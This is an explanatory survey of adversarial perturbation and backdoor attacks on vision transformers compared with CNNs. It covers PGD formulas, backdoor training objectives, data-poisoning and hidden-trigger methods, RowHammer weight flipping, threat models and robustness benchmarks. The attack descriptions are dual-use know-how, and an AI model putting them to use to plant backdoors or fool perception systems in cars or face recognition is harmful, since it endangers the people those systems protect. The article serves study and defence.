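# Backdoor and adversarial attacks on vision transformers, and what they mean for driving and biometric identification

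## What are vision transformers, adversarial inputs and backdoors?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network for image recognition that cuts a picture into small squares and passes information between all of them. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the design from language processing, where transformers treat a sentence as a sequence of words. Until then, convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the picture, had dominated image recognition.

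An attacker can make either kind of network err with an adversarial input, an image altered so that a model trained without tampering misclassifies it. An attacker can also plant a backdoor before the model is used. This is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an image contains a chosen trigger, such as a sticker. Both attacks are a particular concern for vehicles and face recognition, where a wrong label can mean that a car does not stop or a door opens to a stranger.

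### From image to label

A computer stores a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A ViT with 16-pixel patches cuts the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies each patch's numbers by a matrix of learned weights (the linear embedding) to get a vector of fixed length, the patch's token. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, this vector happens to have 768 entries too.

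The tokens alone don't record where each patch was in the image, so the model adds a learned position vector to each one. These vectors contain no information about the image's layout at the start of training, but by the end, patches that are close together or in the same row or column have similar vectors. The model also puts an extra token, called the class token, at the front of the sequence, for a total of 197 tokens. The class token gathers information from the whole image rather than representing any one part of it.

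They now pass through 12 layers. Each layer has a self-attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes every token separately. For self-attention the model computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value flows across. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

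$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where *d* is the length of a query. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum over all tokens, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Each token's output is then a weighted average of all 197 values. The division by √*d* keeps the scores moderate; Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, suspected that large scores would otherwise leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from.

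For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first score to 6 increases its weight to 0.99 and leaves almost nothing for the other two, an effect that some attacks exploit.

ViT-Base runs 12 such operations ("heads") side by side in every layer, each with its own learned matrices. After the last layer, a classifier uses only the class token to compute one score per class, e.g. 1,000 scores for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A final softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the most probable class is the model's prediction.

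### Local filters and mixed designs

In a CNN, each value in a layer depends only on a small neighbourhood in the layer before, and the same filter is applied at every position. A 3 by 3 filter covers nine pixels. A second such layer widens the view to 5 by 5 and a third to 7 by 7, so opposite corners of the image influence a common value only deep in the network. ViTs are not restricted to small neighbourhoods. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention reaches and found that, even in the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image while others stayed local.

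This freedom means that ViTs need more training data. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, they scored a few percentage points below comparable ResNets, a common family of CNNs. With 14 to 300 million images, they matched or outperformed them. This makes studies of attacks harder to interpret, because the ViTs and CNNs being compared often differ in training as well as architecture.

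The line between vision transformers and CNNs is not sharp. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes even the patch embedding of a plain ViT as a convolution, with a filter as wide as the patch that moves one full patch at a time. Other designs, such as *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), borrow far more from CNNs. Swin starts from patches of only 4 by 4 pixels, which gives 3,136 tokens for a 224-pixel image. Full attention would need almost 10 million weights per head, so Swin computes attention inside windows of 7 by 7 patches. It shifts the window grid by three patches in the next layer so that information can pass between neighbouring windows. Between stages it merges each group of 2 by 2 tokens into one, much as a CNN shrinks its feature maps. The grid shrinks from 56 by 56 tokens to 7 by 7, and a single window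 covers the whole image only in the last stage.

DETR, the object detector introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), contains a complete CNN. This CNN, a ResNet, first reduces the image to a feature map 32 times smaller on each side. A transformer encoder then relates the positions in this map to one another, and a decoder turns a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, into labelled boxes or "no object" predictions. Any change to the pixels must pass through the whole CNN before it reaches an attention layer. A weakness found in ViT-Base may therefore be absent from DETR or have a different cause there, although both are called transformers.

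### Adversarial perturbations

Training adjusts a model's weights so that its loss falls. The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label: about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. An attacker can turn the procedure round, leave the weights alone and adjust the image so that the loss rises. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a maximisation over a set of allowed changes. For the most common such set it reads

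$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the model's weights and δ the adversarial perturbation. The condition under the "max" is a norm bound, which means no single number in the image may change by more than ε.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. A bound of 4/255 therefore lets an attacker move each value up or down by at most four steps. A red value of 128 can end anywhere from 124 to 132, a shift of at most 1.6% of the full range, which a viewer would hardly notice. But the attacker can change all 150,528 values at once and choose the direction of each change to increase the loss, so the tiny effects add up at the output.

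The standard way to find such a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for every colour value whether the loss would rise if the value went up or down. All values then move one small step α in the harmful direction, and the attacker pulls back any that have left the permitted range. The cycle repeats, often between five and a few dozen times:

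$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\!\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for the pulling back. The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. A single full-size step gives the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack.

To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from two small datasets. The final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that rare points with higher loss could exist. Withstanding PGD therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe.

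The norm bound is a convention that suits digital images. An adversarial patch is instead limited to one visible region, where its pixels may take any value. This region need not line up with the image patches of a ViT.

### Backdoors

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the first backdoor attack on image classifiers in *BadNets*. The attack targets a user who pays someone else to train a model, or downloads one, and accepts it if it does well on held-out test images. In one experiment, they trained a traffic sign detector that reliably responded to a trigger such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. The user had fixed the architecture, so the attacker could not add a separate trigger detector and had to train a single set of weights to both recognize ordinary signs and respond to the trigger.

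Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, give the general form of that double task:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}L(f_\theta(x),y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{trig}}}L(f_\theta(T(x)),y_{\text{target}})$$

The left sum is the ordinary training loss on clean images. In the right sum, *T* inserts the trigger, and the loss is low only if the model outputs the attacker's target class. A common choice is *T(x)* = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*t*, where *t* is the trigger pattern and *m* its strength at each pixel. The pattern replaces a corner of the image if *m* is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and becomes a faint overlay if *m* is small everywhere. A patch-wise trigger exactly fills one image patch of a ViT, which is about 0.5% of the image in the example above.

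The attacker doesn't need to run the training for this formula to apply. If the dataset already contains triggered images with false labels, a victim who minimises the ordinary loss unknowingly minimises both sums. The poisoning rate, which is the share of examples the attacker has altered, then sets the weight of the right-hand sum. At a rate of 1% in a dataset of 50,000 images, that sum contains 500 terms. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dirty-label poisoning, which uses such false labels, from clean-label poisoning, where every altered image keeps a plausible label and the attacker has to create the association less directly. The survey also covers attackers who edit a finished model's weights or flip single bits of them in memory.

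### The two attacks side by side

| | Adversarial perturbation | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | When the model is in use | Before use, then again to present the trigger |
| What the attacker must touch | The input | Training data, training code or weights, and later the input |
| What the attacker computes | Usually a new change for each image | Usually one trigger, good for many images |
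| What the victim sees in ordinary testing | Normal accuracy | Normal accuracy |

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) identifies backdoor poisoning as the only class that requires control over both training and test data. That is a demanding requirement, and studies differ considerably in how much access they assume the attacker has. A backdoor attacker can choose the trigger, whereas the pattern of an adversarial perturbation depends on the model's existing weaknesses. Gu and colleagues described adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if those bugs were fixed, because networks are meant to respond to particular features of an image.

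The last row of the table does not show that perturbations are easier to test for than backdoors. A model's owner can run PGD on it and measure the damage from perturbations, but cannot run the corresponding test for a backdoor because the owner does not know the trigger.

Adversarial inputs and backdoors overlap only partly within one model. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) applied PGD with a bound of 8/255 to backdoored ViTs trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. If perturbed clean images spread evenly over the 99 wrong classes, about 1% would land in the backdoor's target class. The measured share was 0.2% for a trigger blended over the whole image and 2 to 4% for one that warps the image slightly. So PGD did not generally rediscover the backdoor, though it came closer for some of the subtle triggers. When PGD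 was applied to triggered images instead, roughly 20 to 50% of them returned to their original class.

### Measuring success

Three measures recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that produce the error the attacker wants. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this term for triggered images, while other papers use it for perturbed ones.

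Suppose a traffic sign classifier has ten classes and a test set of 100 images for each. It labels 960 of the 1,000 images correctly, a clean accuracy of 96%. An attacker wants the model to output "speed limit" and adds the trigger to the 900 images of other signs. If the model labels 873 of them "speed limit", the attack success rate (ASR) is 97%. If it labels 18 correctly, the robust accuracy is 2%. The remaining nine are assigned to other wrong classes, so the two figures need not add up to 100%. The 100 real speed limit signs are excluded because even a model with no backdoor would label nearly all of them "speed limit", and counting them would give it an ASR of about 10%.

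An attacker now runs PGD at 4/255 on all 1,000 clean images, and the model still classifies 120 correctly. Its robust accuracy is therefore 12%. The ASR is 88% if every wrong answer counts, or 87.5% (840 of 960) counting only the images the model classified correctly before the attack. The gap is small here but grows quickly for a model with poor clean accuracy.

Real figures can be similar to the invented ones. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) poisoned less than 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class set, by adding a small square in the corner. Their ViT reached 98.93% clean accuracy and an ASR of 98.47%. A ResNet18 poisoned the same way reached 96.77% clean accuracy and an ASR of 97.17%. A buyer who tested only on clean images would have preferred the ViT, even though its backdoor was slightly more reliable.

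Small differences in robust accuracy between two models may be due to chance when few images are tested. Shao and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the entire ImageNet test set but robust accuracy on 1,000 images, because attacks take time to compute. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

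## What do studies assume the attacker can see and change?

An attack success rate applies only to the attacker that a study describes. This description, called a threat model, states what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and by how much. A trigger that works almost every time for someone who trained the model may be useless to someone who can only add photographs to a public dataset.

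NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) offers a standard vocabulary that includes six attacker capabilities. Four are control over training data, model parameters, test inputs and the source code of the learning algorithm. The fifth is query access, which means submitting inputs and reading the model's outputs. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can alter training images but not their labels. The attacker's knowledge is separate from these capabilities. Someone running PGD usually knows every weight in the model but cannot change any of them, while someone who poisons a dataset may never see the model.

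### The goal

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack needs a particular one. An untargeted attack is enough for someone who wants a face recognition system to miss them, but passing as a certain employee requires a targeted attack. On ImageNet, any of 999 wrong classes counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so success rates for the two goals are not comparable.

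*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) use untargeted adversarial patches. Backdoors are usually targeted, but studies differ in which images the trigger has to work on. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues) pairs one source class with one target class, such as mountain bikes and iPods, and counts only triggered images from the source class. *You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues) tries to make the model classify triggered images from every other class as "bullfrog". NIST reserves the term "targeted poisoning" for a different kind of attack, on a few specific test images.

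### Knowledge

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data. Researchers study such a strong attacker mainly to find out how a model or a defence holds up in the worst case. Papers on ViTs use the term more loosely. Lovisotto and colleagues use it for an attacker with access to the model's internals, including the outputs of intermediate layers. In *DF-LoGiT*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) use it for an attacker who has a published file of trained weights but no data, which NIST would call "gray-box". Liu and colleagues use it for an attacker who also chooses the architecture and runs the training.

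An attacker with query access sees only the model's output labels or confidence scores. Scores are more informative because the attacker can change the image slightly and see whether the probability of a wrong class rises. Measuring the full gradient this way would take at least one query for each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-pixel image, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Query attacks therefore estimate the gradient with fewer queries or use other kinds of search. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial image on a different model that they have full access to, then tries it on the target.

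### The point of access

The most limited attackers have access only to the training data. Doan and colleagues assume a third party who supplies images and labels but cannot change the architecture, the training settings or the software that later runs the model. Subramanya and colleagues assume access to part of the training data, or at least knowledge of its classes. They also consider a victim who hands all of the training to the attacker, which gives the attacker far more power, but their experiments require only poisoned data. An attacker who cannot change the labels is further limited to clean-label poisoning.

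An attacker who runs the training can also change the loss function, the code and the weights. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attacker, a malicious cloud provider. The provider does not know which images the client will use to check the finished model, and expects the client to scan it for backdoors. The attacker in Liu and colleagues' study also trains the model, then publishes it for others to download.

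Other studies assume an attacker who alters the model after training and need not have been involved in making it. In Lv, Ma and colleagues (2021), *DBIA*, an insider at a model-sharing site takes someone else's trained transformer, alters it and puts it back. The insider has no data from the model's original task and uses unrelated images instead. Shen and colleagues assume an attacker who uses no data at all, does no training and leaves the architecture unchanged. Both attackers need to get a modified file to the victim.

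An attacker can still change a model's weights once it is running. In *TrojViT*, Zheng, Lou and Jiang (2022) consider an attacker who flips individual bits of the weights in a computer's working memory using RowHammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly reading their neighbours. This attacker must know the model's architecture, its weights, where they are in memory, and the patch size. The paper also covers a simpler attack, in which the attacker uploads a poisoned model.

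*Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker is a cloud provider that adapts a ViT to a customer's task by training a few extra tokens, called prompts, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The provider can later attach one more token that switches a backdoor on, and remove it when the customer runs tests. Under the threat model, the provider cannot control the images the customer submits, yet the backdoor needs a trigger in the image. The attack therefore requires an accomplice among the people whose images reach the service, or some other way to insert the trigger.

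The last thing an attacker may be able to change is the input. NIST groups all such changes under control of test data, but it discusses physical attacks separately. In those, a printed pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting and the limits of the camera. The ViT attacks described here start with a digital image. Fu and colleagues can therefore fill exactly one of the model's 196 image patches, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't choose where the patch grid will fall.

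### The limits

The choice of norm affects which change counts as larger. The ℓ∞ bound, the usual one for PGD, caps each value separately. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Liu and colleagues tested triggers with an ℓ2 norm of 1, on colour values between 0 and 1. A trigger of that size, spread evenly over the 768 values of one image patch, changes each value by 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, or about 9/255. A perturbation that changes every value in the whole image by 4/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, so it is larger than the evenly spread trigger in ℓ2 norm but smaller in ℓ∞ norm.

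Studies of adversarial patches instead limit the area the attacker can change. Fu and colleagues let the attacker use any pixel values in one to four image patches (0.5 to 2% of the picture) and choose the most influential patches for each image. Lovisotto and colleagues fix the location in advance, which gives their attacker less freedom even when the patch covers the same area.

Stealth can refer to the training data, the triggered image or the model's internal behaviour. Subramanya and colleagues test an attack that hides the trigger from anyone inspecting the training set but later shows it as a visible 30 by 30 pixel square. The WaNet attack warps images so slightly that the trigger is hard to see, but it gives the poisoned training images false labels. Liu and colleagues also try to keep the model's attention maps normal in case the user examines them. A buyer who receives only the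 model's weights has no training images to inspect, so Abbasi and colleagues include the defender's access in their threat-model taxonomy.

The following table records the assumptions of eleven ViT studies. Every backdoor attacker must also get the trigger into an input later.

| Study | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doan and colleagues | Targeted | Training data | Training images and labels | Under 10% poisoned |
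| Subramanya and colleagues | Targeted, one source class | Some training data or its classes; model features for one attack | Training images; labels in two of three attacks | 600 images, about 0.05% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Targeted | Architecture, weights, part of the pre-training data | Training images and labels | 10% poisoned; trigger within one image patch |
| Gong and colleagues | Targeted | Model and training data, but not the client's validation data | Training process | 0.5 to 20% poisoned by default |
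| Liu and colleagues | Targeted | Full | Architecture, training and published weights | 1 to 2% poisoned; ℓ2 penalty on the trigger |
| Yang and colleagues | Targeted, can be switched off | Model and customer's training data | Prompt training and running service | ℓ∞ bound on the trigger |
| Lv and colleagues | Targeted | Trained model, no task data | Published weights | At most 6% of parameters tuned |
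| Shen and colleagues | Targeted | Published weights, no data | Published weights | No training; architecture unchanged |
| Zheng and colleagues | Targeted | Architecture, weights, patch size, a few test images | Weights in memory, or an uploaded model | Few bits changed; small trigger |
| Fu and colleagues | Untargeted | Gradients and attention values | Input image | One to four image patches, any pixel values |
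| Lovisotto and colleagues | Untargeted | Full model internals | Input image | One patch in a fixed place, about 0.5% of the image for ViTs |

None of these attackers works from the model's answers alone. The table therefore mostly shows what strong attackers could do, and provides little evidence about what an outsider could do by probing a closed system.

### From 600 poisoned images to 128,000

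ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. To attack models trained on it, Subramanya and colleagues use 600 poisoned images, about 0.05% of the total, while Yuan and colleagues poison 10%, or about 128,000. One person could prepare and upload 600 images by hand, but placing 128,000 in someone else's dataset would require control over a large part of its supply.

The difference is even clearer within the target class. An ImageNet class has roughly 1,300 training images. Yuan and colleagues take their poisoned images from other classes and relabel them all "bullfrog", so that class would grow to about 129,000 images, 99% of them poisoned. Anyone who counted the images in each class would notice. Subramanya and colleagues add their 600 poisoned images to a class of normal size, where they make up about a third of the total. That is a large share of one class despite the tiny overall rate,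 but a count would be much less likely to raise suspicion.

The number of classes also affects how much relabelling enlarges the target class. Doan and colleagues give the same 10% ceiling, but one of their datasets is CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. Relabelling fewer than 5,000 images would at most double the target class.

The poisoning rate hardly limits an attacker who runs the training. Liu and colleagues poison 1% of ImageNet, about 12,800 images, but the victim receives only the finished model, not the images. The attacker can choose whichever rate best balances clean accuracy and a reliable trigger.

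### Poisoning that needs the model's weights

Some attackers who change only the training data still need a model to design their changes. An attacker who uses a plain white square as the trigger does not. To align the square with a ViT's patch grid, the attacker needs to know the patch size and how the victim resizes images, but not the model's weights.

The hidden-trigger attack that Subramanya and colleagues test is different. It is a clean-label attack, in which the attacker starts with a correctly labelled photograph of the target class, *x*<sub>target</sub>, and a source image with the trigger pasted on it, *x*<sub>trig</sub>. The attacker then looks for a poisoned image *z* that solves

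$$\min_z\|f(z)-f(x_{\text{trig}})\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z-x_{\text{target}}\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

Here *f* maps an image to a network's internal features. The condition on the right keeps *z* close to the target photograph, so that *z*'s label looks correct to a person. The expression on the left brings the features of *z* close to those of the triggered image. The attacker needs a model to calculate *f*, and needs that model's weights to find *z* by following gradients.

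The victim's training procedure also helps this attacker. Subramanya and colleagues freeze the body of the network and train only the final linear layer. If the attacker used the same network to compute the poison, the poisoned image keeps the features the attacker planned. Retraining every layer would change how the network computes features, and the poisoned image's features might no longer resemble those of the triggered image.

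Yuan and colleagues call their attack data poisoning because the attacker cannot alter the training schedule. Yet they assume the attacker knows the full architecture and all the weights, and uses them to optimise a trigger that draws the model's attention. The triggers in their preliminary experiments, white squares and a blended picture of Hello Kitty, can be made without knowing the weights. The paper thus describes two attackers who have the same control over the data but very different knowledge of the model.

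When comparing earlier work with their own, Zheng and colleagues write that the attacks studied by Subramanya and colleagues and by Doan and colleagues may not need the model's parameters. This is true of the pasted squares and the image warping, but not of the hidden trigger. Keeping the weights secret would therefore not protect against a pasted square, and would stop a hidden-trigger attacker only if no public model had similar enough features.

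## Are vision transformers harder to fool with small pixel changes than convolutional networks?

Plain ViTs withstand extremely small perturbations better than common CNNs. The advantage shrinks when researchers match the models' size and training, and it vanishes at the perturbation limits most studies use, where undefended models of both kinds fail on almost every image. Researchers disagreed about this for years, partly because they compared different models under different attacks, and partly because some also counted blurred photographs and sketches, which involve no attacker, as tests of robustness.

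### Public models compared as they are

Shao and colleagues attacked published models on 1,000 ImageNet images, using 40 steps of untargeted PGD and, separately, AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and one query attack. It has no settings to tune, so a badly chosen step size cannot weaken it.

The perturbation bounds ranged from 0.001 to 0.01, on colour values between 0 and 1. The lowest is about a quarter of the smallest colour change an ordinary image file can store, so saving the image in one would round the perturbation away. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent for six of the models.

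| Model | Clean | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 with SAM | 76.7 | 63.4 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 0.1 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S (CNN) | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d (CNN) | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

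At 0.001, the plain ViTs score far higher than the CNNs, including ConvNeXt, a recent CNN that borrows many transformer design features. The ViTs had more training data because they were pretrained on 14 million images, but this probably doesn't explain their higher scores. A ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images scored only 8.1% under AutoAttack, less than the ResNet in the table, which had no pretraining.

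But training method matters a great deal too. Training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The ordinary and SAM-trained ViT-B/16 models have the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy, but they differ by 20 points under AutoAttack, compared with 27 points between the ordinary ViT-B/16 and the ResNet.

The study also used randomised smoothing to compare how often each model's answers could be guaranteed against small changes. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image, and a clear enough majority proves that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 norm can change the answer. At a norm of 0.5, ViT-S/16 gave a correct and guaranteed answer for 39.7% of images and ResNet50 for 26.8%. Part of this gap may come from the denoising network placed in front of the classifier. With it, accuracy on noisy images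 was 64.8% for the ViT and 47.8% for the ResNet.

### Coarse and fine detail

Shao and colleagues attribute the ViTs' lead to the kind of detail the models use. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad changes in brightness and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. CNNs can pick up faint high-frequency patterns that happen to correlate with a label in the training data. These patterns improve accuracy on unaltered images, but an attacker can overwrite them with tiny changes.

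To test this, they computed a standard PGD perturbation, filtered it to keep only its low or high frequencies, and added the result to the image. The low-frequency filter kept a block of 32 by 32 components out of 224 by 224, and the high-frequency filter kept 192 by 192. At a bound of 0.01, the low-frequency part left ViT-B/16 with 55.8% robust accuracy and ResNet50-32x4d with 59.0%. The high-frequency part left the ViT with 33.4% and the ResNet with 3.3%. The ViT was therefore more robust only to the high-frequency part, and the complete perturbation reduced both models' accuracy to below 1%.

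Similarly, when ViT-B/16 receives features from a ResNet instead of raw image patches, its clean accuracy rises from 75.7% to 84.0%, but its robust accuracy against the high-frequency part of the perturbation drops from 33.4% to 7.3%.

The filter was applied after PGD had finished, so this experiment did not search for the most damaging low-frequency perturbation. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) attacked the frequencies directly. A Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by its magnitude (how strong it is) and its phase (where its crests lie). They compared attacks that changed pixels, magnitudes or phases and distorted the image by the same amount.

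Changing pixels worked best against ResNet50 and ResNet152, while changing phases worked best against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. At distortions strong enough for most attacks to succeed, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to changes in phase and magnitude. At very faint distortions, roughly one step out of 255 per colour value or less, the ViTs were about as robust as the ResNets to phase and magnitude changes, and the ResNets were the weakest against pixel changes.

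The phase attack on ViT-B mainly distorted coarse structure. When Kim and colleagues restricted it to the highest frequencies, it did the least damage to ViT-B but became more effective against ResNet50. They also combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these mixtures to the class of the image that supplied the phases, while ResNet50 did so for only 2.0%. Both studies find that ViTs depend less on fine detail, but this protects them only against attacks whose changes are mostly fine detail.

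A pixel attacker can in principle produce any image that a phase attacker can, with the same distortion. If changing phases works better against a ViT, the pixel search must have missed some effective perturbations. Kim and colleagues suggest that this happens because moving in a straight line through pixel space moves a ViT's internal features along a bent path, which makes the search less effective. Some of the robustness that ViTs show against pixel attacks may therefore reflect the difficulty of the search. However, Shao and colleagues reported a check indicating that insufficient optimisation did not cause their ViTs' greater robustness.

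### Equal size and equal training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues considered the early comparisons unfair because they set ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, against ViT-B, with about 86 million. The two models also had different training data, schedules and image augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT with about 22 million weights that learns well from ImageNet alone. They trained both for 100 epochs (passes through the data), after which ResNet-50 classified 76.9% of unaltered images correctly and DeiT-S 76.8%.

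Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 0.001, DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. On 50,000 test images, this four-point gap is too large to be chance, but it is far smaller than the 35-point gap between ViT-S/16 and the ResNet in the table above. At 4/255, both models had 0% accuracy.

To compare the models at the larger bound, Bai and colleagues had to train them on perturbed images, a defence called adversarial training. DeiT-S at first reached only about 4% accuracy against five-step PGD, because its strong augmentation and the perturbations together made the images too hard to learn from. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. The transformer then still led ResNet-50 against AutoAttack at 4/255, with 35.5% accuracy to 26.4%.

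Changing one component, the activation function, closed the gap. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero, while DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. With GELU in place of ReLU, ResNet-50 reached 35.51%, against 35.50% for DeiT-S.

ResNet-50 and the vision transformer DeiT-S can reach equal robustness to pixel changes of up to 4/255, but each needs its own training settings. The common summary, "the same training recipe gives the same robustness", is therefore not quite right. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 with the transformer's optimiser (the rule for updating weights), training collapsed, and strong augmentation made it unstable. When they trained DeiT-S with the CNN's recipe, its accuracy against 100-step PGD fell to 31.9%, close to the ReLU ResNet's 32.3%, but its clean accuracy was about seven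 points lower.

In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues defended their use of published models. They argued that a common training recipe may suit some architectures better than others, so they preferred models that their designers had tuned individually. Training all the models the same way helps to isolate the effect of architecture, but testing published models shows the robustness of what a user would actually download.

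### Forty-nine architectures

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) extended the matched comparison to 49 architectures, training each for 100 epochs with the same light augmentation. The optimisers differed because transformers fail to train with the one that suits most CNNs. The attacks included FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, at ℓ∞ bounds of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. The five most robust models under AutoAttack were all transformers. This contradicts a simple reading of Bai and colleagues, although these models had no adversarial training.

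Differences within each family were also large. WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 are both CNNs with almost the same size and clean accuracy, but they scored 36.6% and 23.7% under PGD at 0.5/255. Swin, a transformer with local attention windows, behaved more like a CNN than like a plain ViT. Switching MobileNetV3, a small CNN, to the transformers' optimiser raised its robustness to PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%, but the same switch mostly made ResNets less robust.

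With the shared training recipe, ViT-B/16 had a clean accuracy of only 66.7%, about ten points below ResNet-50. When Tang and colleagues used a recipe designed for ViTs, clean accuracy rose to 75.1%, but robustness to all the attacks together at the smallest bounds fell from 22.3% to 18.7%. Some of the ViT's robustness under matched training may have come from settings that people would not normally choose in practice.

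*In Transformer We Trust?*, a 2026 review, also attributes early claims that ViTs are more robust to unfair comparisons, and concludes that CNNs can match or beat ViTs against PGD attacks under controlled conditions. That fits Bai and colleagues' results better than Tang and colleagues'. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that these experiments measure performance without analysing the role of attention in adversarial training.

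### Weak attacks and tiny bounds

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack may succeed where PGD fails, and the error can be larger for one model than for another. In the table above, Swin-S has higher robust accuracy than ResNet50-32x4d under PGD (40.0% to 28.2%) but lower under AutoAttack (7.9% to 13.2%), so testing with PGD alone would have ranked the two incorrectly. The plain ViTs keep their lead under AutoAttack. Tang and colleagues found a different reversal, in which ViTs were more robust than ResNets under AutoAttack but less robust under the single-step attack FGSM.

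The bound can change the order too. In the same benchmark, DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt, a CNN, under PGD at 0.5/255 and less robust at 2/255. A short calculation shows why small bounds separate models that larger ones do not. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all colour values, of each value's change times the slope of the loss there. The worst perturbation moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction, so that

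$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)\approx\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Suppose these slopes average 0.002 in size over the 150,528 values of an image, and that the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%. An attack with a bound of 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.3, which lowers the probability to 67%, so the model still chooses the correct label. A bound of 4/255 is almost 16 times larger, so the attack raises the loss by about 4.7 and the probability falls below 1%.

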